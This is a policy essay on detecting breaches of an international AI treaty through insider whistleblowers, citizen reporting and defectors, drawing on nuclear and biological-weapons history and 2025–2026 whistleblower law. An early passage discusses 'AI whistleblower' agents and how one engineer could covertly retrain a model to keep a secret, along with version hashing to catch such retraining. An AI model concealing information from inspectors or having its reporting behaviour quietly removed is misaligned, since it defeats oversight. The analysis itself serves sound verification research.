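As agents replace research staff, fewer people will know about a violation. As a remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that all AI agents doing engineering work could be required to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. These "AI whistleblowers" would in effect replace the human ones.

The main weakness, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that people at the lab could remove this behaviour or never train it. They reply that those people would then know about the violation and could report it themselves.

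This reply depends on how many people it takes to retrain an agent, which may be only one. Cywiński and colleagues taught a model to keep a secret word using a main set of only 300 conversations, plus some trick questions and unrelated chat. One trusted engineer could probably prepare that much material with an AI's help. He would be an extra witness unless he had also helped plan the violation.

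The inspectorate could make retraining harder to hide by testing each version of an agent and recording its hash. The lab could then use only approved versions for research, so it would have to wait for approval whenever it updated a model. Inspectors would also need a way to know that the lab wasn't running other models on undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably produce agents that refused to violate international agreements, at least with the AI systems of that time. They warned that this might be extremely difficult with more advanced systems.

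False reports could also overwhelm the inspectors. If a lab ran 10,000 agent sessions a day and agents wrongly reported one in 1,000, inspectors would receive ten false reports every day. Few labs would accept agents that could message an outside organisation whenever the agents judged it necessary. It would be safer for agents to write their reports to a sealed file at the lab, which inspectors would read on their next visit. The lab could add to the file but not edit it.

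An engineer whose agent refused to write the approval script could still write it by hand, but the sealed file would contain his name and the date of his request.

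## Whistleblower channels alongside interviews

A junior engineer who has noticed the approval script might want to report it herself. If inspectors interview 20 of the lab's 500 researchers at random, she has a 4% chance of being interviewed on each visit. She could email the inspectorate instead, but her employer may monitor her computer.

Interviews and whistleblower reports make up for each other's weaknesses. A routine interview lets the engineer speak to inspectors in private and gives her an innocent reason for meeting them. From her report, the inspectors know to question the team that maintains the scheduling software and to ask who can change the approval step. In the earlier calculation, choosing the right team made exposure ten times as likely. Inspectors can also use interviews to check her report, since she may have misread the code.

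### Regular visits by many staff

Encryption is little help to someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the lab has tampered with. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees meet inspectors in person, in a building that the inspectorate physically secures.

First, the treaty requires the lab to send its relevant staff to the building at regular intervals. The building could be an ordinary office near the lab. Because everyone goes, a visit reveals nothing about the visitor. If all 500 researchers came for 20 minutes every three months, the visits would take about 670 hours a year, or four months' work for one inspector. The largest suppliers have too many employees for this. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000, so only the most relevant could visit. The others could use Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, if nobody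 is watching them closely.

Second, every visit lasts the same amount of time, like the fixed-length meetings that might have helped in Iraq. Otherwise the lab could single out an engineer who stayed for an hour. Twenty minutes may be too short for a complicated report, but she can continue it at her next visit.

Third, the engineer uses the supervised computer, which keeps her screen private, to check the parts of the declaration that concern her work. The inspector hashes the files to confirm that the lab has shown her the same claims it made elsewhere. This helps people who don't know they have anything to report. The engineer may assume that the lab has told the inspectors about the script until she reads in the declaration that a named person reviews every large run.

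The lab and the inspectorate agree in advance on what a researcher may disclose. She can describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look. She can hand over models, data or code only through a system that keeps them confidential. The two sides also agree on what inspectors may ask, so that staff can tell the lab if an inspector presses them for trade secrets.

This last safeguard gives the lab a legitimate reason to question everyone who returns from a visit. A manager who asks "Did they want to know anything about our training methods?" can easily go on to ask what the engineer told them. It would be safer for employees to send complaints about inspectors through their own lawyers.

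### One bit per person

Harack and colleagues consider a version that reveals much less. Members of a designated group travel separately to a neutral facility, and each submits a single bit, in effect a yes or no on whether the state is complying. The facility combines the answers before showing the result to both sides. In another version, a large group uses a digital system over many days, and the system releases anonymised results only at the end.

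A single bit can't leak a training method, but it also can't tell inspectors where to look. False alarms are a further problem. Suppose five of the lab's 500 researchers know of a violation and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, while everyone else has a 0.2% chance of reporting one by mistake or out of spite. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> × 0.998<sup>495</sup> ≈ 88%

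If there is no violation, the chance of at least one report is still 63%. One or more reports should therefore raise an inspector's estimate of the probability of a violation from 50% to only 58%. No reports would lower it to 25%, so silence is more informative, provided nobody has frightened the five people into it.

Harack and colleagues think a state could threaten potential whistleblowers or their families in private before they travel. The state wouldn't need to break the facility's security, because staff would only have to believe that the state's intelligence services could find out who had reported, or that it would punish all of them. They conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

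A commercial lab is somewhere between those settings. If it is hiding something from its own government as well as from inspectors, it can't threaten 500 people without giving all of them the threat itself to report. A government that threatens only the five runs a much smaller risk of being reported.

### Article X of the draft treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments. Scher and colleagues wrote Article X of their draft agreement partly to fill this gap. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, so it would include an electrician who had wired a cluster. They can report actual, attempted or planned violations, including hidden chips, forbidden research and false declarations.

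Besides banning reprisals and voiding gag clauses, the article requires states to offer whistleblowers asylum or humanitarian protection. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend or supplement it so that reporting an AI violation clearly qualifies. States must also set up domestic reporting channels that connect to one run by the treaty's technical body. The technical body's channel and the inspectorate's can both accept anonymous reports, and either would be a better choice than the domestic channel for an engineer who suspects her own government.

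If a report concerns a site that inspectors don't already monitor, they may need a challenge inspection. The host government must let them in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and in the meantime officials from another state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

The weak point is that the council decides by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own labs, however good the report was. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. On a council of two, this would let either country insist on an inspection. A report about the approval script wouldn't need a vote if inspectors already had routine access to the lab.

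### Rewards and false claims

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. Baker and colleagues report that it awarded $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. Almost half of the money went to one person. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips that year and paid 68 people. The awards were mostly for older tips, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest that an inspectorate might have to read many reports for each useful one.

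To make up for losing $3 million in unvested stock, the engineer would need an award from a fine of $10 million at the SEC's highest rate (30%) or $30 million at its lowest (10%). The draft treaty does not impose fines, so rewards would need a separate fund or a domestic law that fines labs.

Rewards may encourage people to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that inspectors can independently confirm. That deals with pure inventions, but an engineer could still write an approval script himself and then report it. If the reward grew with the size of the violation, someone who had found a real one might also wait for it to get worse. A payment that didn't depend on the violation's size and shrank with each month of delay would avoid this. Anyone who helped plan the violation should get only leniency.

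Scher and colleagues note the political objection that rewards may look like paying citizens to betray their country. This would be easier to answer if each government paid its own citizens for exposing companies that had deceived it too, but nobody could expect a government to pay for reports about its own secret project. Rewards may matter less than protection, since most whistleblowers seem to act for moral reasons.

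### The law in late 2026

None of the main American and European laws and bills on AI whistleblowing clearly protects a report to a treaty inspectorate.

| Law or bill | Who may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff whose work involves critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company |
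| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to AI | People who learn of a breach through their work | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in some cases |

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A warning about an approval script alone would rarely meet that test. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

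The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further. It covers reports of any AI-related violation of federal law, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. If Congress made the treaty's limits part of federal law, the script would count as a violation. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. The bill lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" among those who may receive a report but does not mention foreign or international bodies. She could argue that an inspectorate is a regulatory agency, but she would risk losing her job if the argument failed. Until the law names the inspectorate, she would be safer making the same report to an American official.

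Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action on it since its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in August Sayidali and colleagues still described the effort as pending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broader bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, which also includes whistleblower protections. In October, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). Any of these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't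 pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support Grassley's bill but list several gaps. The bill does not mention visas, and courts disagree about whether lost pay includes unvested shares. It also leaves out people who test a lab's models for independent organisations and are not the lab's employees or contractors. They propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. This might help in cases like one at OpenAI, which dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated, she disputes its explanation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

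The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblower reports in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protections were due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026. The AI Office is probably the closest existing equivalent to an international body that takes reports about AI labs. But it deals with breaches of EU law, and the EU can't stop a lab in California from dismissing an engineer who works there.

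### Why inspectors need to ask questions

An anonymous message is often hard to use because nobody can question its author. In July 2025, a self-described Huawei employee alleged in a post that a team there had passed off other companies' models as its own, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*. A research group had already found that the internal values of one Huawei model correlated at 0.927 with those of an Alibaba model, when similar comparisons rarely exceed 0.7. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source code, as is common. The post offered an explanation for the correlation and described attempts to hide the copying, but it was based partly on what colleagues had said. An inspector who met the author could have checked whether he worked there, separated what he saw from what he heard, and asked which files to examine.

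Inspectors should also ask whistleblowers whom they have already told. The same newsletter cites an SEC figure that about 75% of the people who received whistleblower awards in fiscal year 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company. If the junior engineer complained to her manager in October and inspectors asked for the script in November, he would immediately suspect her.

### From first contact to inspection

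Suppose she makes her report during a routine 20-minute visit. After reading the declaration, she says a script in the approval software enters approvals every night at two. The inspector asks how she knows, who else knows, and whom she has told. She found the code while fixing a fault, thinks only the four engineers know about it, and has told nobody. The lab's records show she opened the file. The inspector explains the risks, including that the lab might narrow the suspects to five people, and asks whether she wants the inspectorate to go ahead. She agrees and leaves when her time is up.

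The inspector records her under a number, in a system that inspection teams can't open. A colleague then assesses the report. It is easy to check, because the script is either in the software or not, and it isn't urgent, because the runs are within the treaty's size limits. If she had reported a forbidden run due to start that night, the inspectorate might have had to act immediately and expose her, so the inspector would have needed to discuss that risk with her before she left.

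The inspectorate then adds approval software to the list of things it checks at every lab it covers that quarter, and starts with a different lab. The inspection team receives the new checklist but no explanation. The added checks take several extra days of work, but they may also find similar scripts at other labs. The delay also gives the four engineers time to delete their script. If they do, the daily hashes will show that the software changed, and the lab must still produce the old version.

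Seven weeks later, the team reaches the invented lab and asks for the whole approval system, a month of login records, and the code that assigns jobs to chips. It finds the script and the forty approvals. The inspectors now have their own evidence, so they can question the manager and the four engineers about the code without relying on anyone's report.

They also draw twelve names by lot from the 40-person team. If the whistleblower is among them, the inspectorate should not remove her, because a lab that noticed whom inspectors never interviewed could eventually work out who their sources were. Her interviewers don't know that she made the report. She can tell them truthfully that she had seen the script, or decline to answer, like everyone else.

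The final report cites the code and the logs. When the lab asks whether somebody informed on it, the inspectorate replies, as it does after every inspection, that it never discusses sources. Under the draft treaty, this secrecy would fail if Washington and Beijing received the whistleblower's original statement unredacted, so the exemption for identifying details would have to cover her name, the file she opened and the date.

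The four engineers may still suspect her, because they can look up who opened the file. Three months after her first visit, she returns to the inspectors' building with everyone else, and the inspectors can ask her whether anyone at work has started treating her differently.

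## Reports from citizens and other outsiders

Societal verification means using what ordinary citizens and professionals know to detect treaty violations. Gastelum's *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* divides it into mobilisation, which roughly means asking the public for information, and observation, which roughly means studying what people have already made public. Inspectors may never meet the people who wired the invented lab's second cluster, sold it transformers or live across the road from it. Either method could use what such people know to point inspectors to a site that no declaration mentions and that most of the lab's own staff have never heard of.

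### Inspection by the people

The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens could help monitor a nuclear treaty, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. Two Americans developed the idea separately in the 1950s. Lewis Bohn wrote about "non-physical" inspection, in which inspectors look for people's knowledge of a violation rather than for missiles or factories (Bansak, 2012). RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) likewise proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places".

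Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, called his version of citizen reporting "inspection by the people". He estimated that making 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate a large country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. With so many people involved, a single defector could expose the project. But a secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, and fewer as research agents take over the work.

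The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn set out a plan for a stronger United Nations in *World Peace Through World Law*. Their plan would require anyone who knew of a violation to tell a UN inspection service immediately. The UN would offer rewards to informants and asylum to them and their families, and no nation could punish them. Bohn wanted each government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the international agency. A government that failed to publicise this law would commit a major violation of the treaty. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved wrong.

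Melman's study included polls in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, India and Japan. Support for making it everyone's duty to report secret weapons work ranged from 54% in Britain to 86% in West Germany. The share who said they would report such work in their own country ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. Scientists and engineers were the most willing to report. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, noticed that the question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, so it is unclear how many people had their own government in mind.

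In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev publicly told a scientist that he would sign such a proposal "at any time", but nobody held him to it. According to Bansak, interest faded later in the decade as the Cold War intensified and verification came to focus on reconnaissance satellites. Portnoy tried to revive the idea as a way to tell whether a missile carried one warhead or several, which satellites could not do. Telling what an AI chip is computing is a similar problem.

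### A right or a duty

Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) made the best-known case for a legal right and duty to report. Rotblat was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later campaigned for disarmament. He wanted the duty written into both the treaty and national law, so that telling an international body about a secret bomb would no longer count as treason.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft that the United Nations circulated in 2008, has the fullest legal provisions for citizen reporting. Under Article VII, the duty to report overrides secrecy laws and employment contracts. Governments may not arrest or prosecute people for reporting, and employers may not discriminate against them for it. If a national court or authority rules against someone because of a report, that person can appeal to the treaty's agency, whose decision is final. Someone who confesses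 to a violation before the agency hears of it from another source may escape punishment. States must also include the treaty's rules in the training of relevant staff.

In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017), Mian, Patton and Glaser urged the treaty's negotiators to adopt Rotblat's proposal, but the negotiators did not adopt it.

A universal duty to report may also achieve little. Portnoy expected people who receive contradictory instructions from their government to do nothing, and thought they would report only if they believed the treaty served their country and themselves. Criminal penalties for failing to report would mostly frighten workers such as electricians. An AI treaty could give everyone the right to report but place a duty only on companies that sell large amounts of chips, electricity or computing power. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspicious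 payments.

### Recognising a violation

Portnoy sets four conditions for popular reporting. Enough people must be willing to report, they must have a safe way to do it, they must be likely to learn of a violation and recognise it, and the body that receives the reports must be able to check them.

Recognition could be the hardest condition for AI. Suppose 300 people help to build the second cluster, and each person who realises that it breaks the treaty has a 1% chance of reporting it. If all of them realise, the chance of at least one report is

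1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

If only 30 of them do, the chance falls to 26%. Melman pointed out that people in industry often don't know the final use of what they work on, and wanted inspectors to advertise the signs of a violation.

An AI inspectorate could make reporting easier by letting anyone look up whether an address is a declared data centre. An electrician who had just wired a building full of server racks could then see that it wasn't listed, without needing to understand research agents. A lookup service would be safer than publishing the whole list, which would give spies and saboteurs a convenient set of targets.

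Melman also suggested a good way to test the channel. Inspectors would continually post letters to themselves from all over the country, and a missing or opened letter would warn them of interference. An AI inspectorate could likewise send test messages through its website and make test calls to its telephone lines. The tests would show whether messages arrive, but not whether people are afraid to send them.

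### Vanunu and Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear site, for about nine years until 1985. He took photographs inside and later gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which had a nuclear physicist question him before it published his account in October 1986. Before the account appeared, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement, and Israel barred him from leaving the country after his release in 2004.

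American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had made nuclear weapons. Vanunu added detail, and experts who studied his evidence estimated that Israel could have 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. According to Mian and colleagues, he said at his trial that he had wanted to force Israel to acknowledge the programme and open it to inspection. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having the weapons.

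Mordechai Vanunu's disclosure led to no inspection because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to visit Dimona or question his former colleagues. If an insider reported on an AI lab in a country outside the AI treaty, inspectors would likewise have no right to visit the lab or question its researchers.

### Natanz in 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz that it described as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify the site as a probable uranium enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges and large underground halls.

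American intelligence had reportedly already been watching Natanz. The group credited its own network inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israel supplied the information. Nobody has publicly identified the original sources, so outsiders can't tell what happened to them. The group gained little official favour at first. The United States had listed it as a terrorist organisation, closed its Washington office in 2003 and kept it on the list until 2012.

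Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because its rules at the time required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the visit led to more questions, and later in 2003 the IAEA learned that Iran had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which it should have reported.

A public report can help inspectors even if intelligence agencies already know its contents, because inspectors can cite it without exposing an agency's source. But if an agency gives its information to an exile group and also briefs the inspectors, the inspectors will hear the same story twice and may think that two sources agree.

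### Who outside a lab could notice

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes contractors and local residents among the people who might report an undeclared data centre. The table adds other outsiders who might notice something at the invented lab.

| Outsider | What they could notice | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | Undeclared projects and sites, informal approval habits, who worked on what | Anything that changed after they left |
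| Chip and equipment suppliers | Large orders, delivery addresses, repairs at an unlisted site | What the chips compute; sales through a middleman |
| Cloud companies | How many chips a customer rents, for how long, and who pays | The purpose of the work; the real customer behind a shell company |
| Power companies | A large new connection, heavy use day and night | Whether the site does AI research or mines cryptocurrency |
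| Construction workers | Racks, cooling and wiring that don't match the building permit | Who will use the building |
| Academic collaborators | A colleague who stops publishing, or results that imply an undisclosed method | Work done entirely inside the lab |
| Local residents | Noise, guards, lorries | Almost everything inside |

Former staff are the only people in the table likely to know about the approval script. The others are much more useful for finding the second cluster. With servers and cooling, an H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a hidden facility with 10,000 of them would use about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. The power company would know about that. Sixteen chips, the number at which the draft AI treaty starts to require monitoring, need about as much power as a small shop, so the company would not notice them.

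A state can also try to avoid these witnesses. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could put a data centre inside a power plant, pay through shell companies, use older chips, or build underground and release the heat into a large body of water. Each requires more people, such as the power plant's engineers.

Rotblat wanted scientists to form watchdog organisations that kept a register of colleagues and noted job changes, gaps in publication, unexplained purchases and unusually heavy recruitment. Some of these signs are now less useful for AI, since leading labs already keep much of their research secret and AI agents let a project grow without hiring. Chip purchases are still a useful sign. A sudden gap in publication might also be informative if an academic normally publishes every few months.

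### Closed societies and informers

One objection is that people in closed societies will report less. Melman conceded that inspectors in the Soviet sphere might have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring. Rotblat argued that even a dictatorship would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory if it joined the treaty, and that inspectors need only a few genuine reports. Portnoy thought that governments could be allowed to veto what the international body told their citizens, since only the channel from citizens to inspectors has to be free, and that this might make them more willing to accept the system.

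These replies show that people in a closed country can send reports, but they don't remove the imbalance. An AI inspectorate might receive hundreds of reports about American labs and three about Chinese ones. It should not conclude from this that Chinese labs comply better. Washington would probably also complain that its openness had brought it more inspections. The inspectorate could reduce the imbalance by relying more on its own satellite images, power data and random visits in places where people rarely report.

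Independent analysts may be biased in the opposite direction. The Princeton workshop report notes that most groups that study satellite images of nuclear sites are in the United States and Western Europe, and that they tend to examine countries their governments already distrust. If inspectors treated these groups' findings as a neutral sample, they would scrutinize some countries too much and others too little. Commissioning the same checks for every country would help correct this.

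Many people would also dislike a system that encouraged them to inform on their colleagues. Rotblat admitted that it carried "the taint of disloyalty", but hoped that legal approval and a growing loyalty to mankind would remove the stigma. That loyalty is a lot to expect from someone who might lose her friends by reporting them. His register of colleagues would also look like spying to many of the people on it. An AI inspectorate could limit the damage by accepting reports only about sites, chips, training runs and agents. It would delete anything about a colleague's opinions or private life, and never pass it to a government.

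### Sorting the reports

Most reports will be wrong. Portnoy took his model from the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened individuals' complaints against their governments. By 1970 the Commission had received more than 4,600 complaints. It rejected about 95% without asking the accused government to comment and about 150 more after hearing from the government, which left 53.

He proposed a similar procedure for arms control. The international body would pass each report to a rival power, which would compare it with its own intelligence. If the report still looked serious, the accused state would have to explain itself, perhaps by providing documents or allowing an inspection. It would face sanctions only if it could not explain itself or would not correct the violation.

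The rival has the satellites and the motive to check, but giving it the whole report could expose the person who wrote it and reveal legitimate secrets. The information-sharing rule in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. It would be safer to remove the writer's name and ask the rival a narrow question about several places at once, such as whether any of ten warehouses gives off unusual heat.

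Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, investigated the good faith of people who gave their names and perhaps penalised deliberate lies. He also warned that a government planning a violation might send hoaxes to discredit the system. Such hoaxes are now much easier to produce, because an AI model could write 100,000 plausible reports overnight. But ignoring anonymous reports would exclude many honest people, so it is better to judge a report by whether it contains something inspectors can check, such as an address, a date, a delivery number or a photograph.

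Suppose the inspectorate receives 1,000 checkable reports in a year, of which 20 are true. A check of satellite images supports 90% of the true reports, but also 10% of the false ones. That leaves 18 true reports and 98 false ones, so inspectors who started interviewing at this point would waste their time in about five cases out of six. A second, independent check of the same quality, perhaps using electricity records, would leave about 16 true reports and 10 false ones. The two checks would have rejected about four true reports, so the inspectorate should keep rejected reports in case another report mentions the same place.

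Reports that repeat one another need careful handling, because fifty messages about one building may all come from the same online post. Two messages that give different details, one about the wiring and the other about the guards, are better evidence.

### From a report to a list of interviews

An electrician tells the inspectorate that she wired a building outside another city for 15 megawatts in spring. The permit called it a cold store, but she saw server racks, and a delivery note had the invented lab's name on it. The inspectorate asks what she saw herself and what her foreman told her. Satellite images show that the building gives off heat all year, as a cold store would. The electricity records are more useful, because demand barely changes between January and July, whereas a cold store should need more power in summer.

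The inspectors then list the people whose help such a cluster would have required:

- the foreman and the power company's engineer, who would know how much power the customer wanted and who the customer was
- the supplier of the cooling equipment, who would know where it went
- the lab's purchasing manager, who may have approved the payments
- a network engineer, because researchers elsewhere need a connection to the cluster
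- the compute manager, who might know of jobs that ran outside the declared sites
- the executive who controls the budget.

Inspectors should try to question the outsiders and the lab's staff on the same day. To protect an electrician who reported one building, they should also ask about two or three others and speak to the crews who worked there. They would ask the lab's purchasing manager, "Which sites did you buy cooling equipment for last year?" before showing him the supplier's delivery record.

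The treaty's interview clause must cover outsiders as well as the lab's staff. Even a convincing report does not guarantee access to the building. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which in 1993 refused a special inspection that the IAEA had demanded after receiving intelligence. If a government similarly kept inspectors out of the cold store, the foreman and the engineer might be the best witnesses available.

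## How far to trust defectors

A government that keeps inspectors out of a building can't always stop someone who worked there from leaving the country and describing it. A defector is an insider who leaves a state or programme and tells another side about it. Defectors gave Western governments their first detailed picture of the Soviet Union's biological weapons. They also helped convince the United States that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

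### Two scientists from Biopreparat

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the work included genetically engineered pathogens. Christopher Davis, one of the British officials who debriefed him, told PBS that Britain had suspected such a programme throughout the 1980s but could not back up its claims until Pasechnik arrived.

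*Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that a second defector confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992. The second defector was Ken Alibek, the programme's second most senior scientist. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that he had spent 17 years in Biopreparat and gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (The Times, 2001) reports that Russia admitted to the programme after Boris Yeltsin became president.

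Pasechnik and Alibek defected three years apart, to different countries, and each described an organisation he had helped to run. Their accounts were not fully independent. Britain had shared Pasechnik's information with Washington, so Alibek's questioners probably knew what to ask. Both men also had gaps in their knowledge, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level military decisions. Some specialists later doubted Alibek's more dramatic claims, including that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with Ebola.

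### Curveball

Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed "Curveball", told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. In October 2002, largely because of him, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, repeated the claim about mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The factories did not exist, and al-Janabi admitted in an interview with the *Guardian* that he had invented them (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2011).

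A US presidential commission investigated the failure in 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes three main problems with how the agencies handled him.

American intelligence could not question him. The Germans said he would refuse to speak to Americans and knew no English. An American official met him once, in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent, and noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The Pentagon unit that distributed his reports did not try to check him, because it considered itself just a "conduit".

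Officials also mistook repetition for confirmation. The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about mobile factories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied almost 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three later retracted his story. Another came from an exile group, and the Pentagon had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. It did not withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. The commission added that repeated items in the president's daily briefing could look like growing evidence even if they all came from one person.

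Finally, the doubts did not reach the people who needed to hear them. In autumn 2002 a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up, but that Germany would deny this if asked. Some CIA officers argued against using him, but the commission found that their criticism became milder when they put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. The CIA's director and his deputy did not remember receiving the warnings. Powell spent days trying to remove dubious claims from his speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone had told him about the doubts.

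The agencies could have caught the lie earlier. By 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the lorries used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. Other evidence became available only after the invasion. Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. He claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

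A former CIA deputy director defended the agency in the Los Angeles Times (2004), saying that Curveball's account was detailed and made sense, and that intelligence officers often can't go back to a source. This is a fair description of intelligence work, but it is also a reason to tell readers how weak the evidence is. The October 2002 estimate called Curveball "credible", but its drafters apparently meant only that the factories he described were technically plausible.

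### Hussein Kamel's debriefing

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records his three-hour interview with UN inspectors two weeks later. He confirmed that Iraq had developed uranium centrifuges at Rashdiyah, a site it was still concealing, and had produced a longer-lasting form of the nerve agent VX. He said that two missile launchers and many blueprints were still hidden, but also that "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." Iraq responded to his defection by handing over hundreds of thousands of pages on its nuclear programme, according to the United Nations (1995). In speeches quoted by the media-watch group FAIR, Powell and Vice President Dick Cheney used the defection to show how much Iraq had concealed, and gave no weight to what Kamel had said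 about destruction. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, and apparently its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War. There had been reasons to treat Kamel's account with caution, since he first said that Iraq destroyed the biological weapons after inspectors arrived, then that it did so before, and he might have wanted to play down what he had left behind. But he told the inspectors that he would work against the regime, and saying that its weapons were gone did nothing to help him, so that part of his account deserved more weight than it got. Nobody could question him again after February 1996, when he returned to Iraq and the regime had him killed.

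### Why defectors mislead

Curveball probably lied at first to get asylum, as the CIA later suspected. An officer who distrusted him had noticed that he was more forthcoming when he needed help resettling, and his reporting declined once he had the equivalent of a green card. In the 2011 interview he said he had wanted to bring down Saddam, and he may have had both motives.

Exile politics played a larger part in the case of Adnan al-Haideri, a civil engineer. In December 2001 he told the *New York Times* that he had worked on secret weapons facilities in underground wells, in private villas and beneath a Baghdad hospital. Domowitz (2001), in *Iraqi Defector Describes Iraq's Hidden Weapons Sites to NY Times*, reports that the interview was arranged by the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an umbrella group of Saddam's opponents that wanted the United States to help overthrow him. According to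 *John Hannah* (The American Conservative), al-Haideri claimed to have visited 20 secret sites, and a CIA polygraph test had indicated deception three days before the article appeared. American officials took him back to Iraq in early 2004 to point out the sites, but found no evidence of weapons work. *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (New York Times, 2004) concluded that the newspaper and the government had apparently been "taken in".

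The polygraph was right about al-Haideri, but another INC source passed a polygraph test a few months before the Pentagon labelled him a fabricator. How a story changes may be a better clue. Rampton summarises a report based on the diaries of a former INC field leader, who said that senior INC figures had coached defectors. The defectors' first accounts were precise about things like missile stocks, but some of their most provocative claims came only later.

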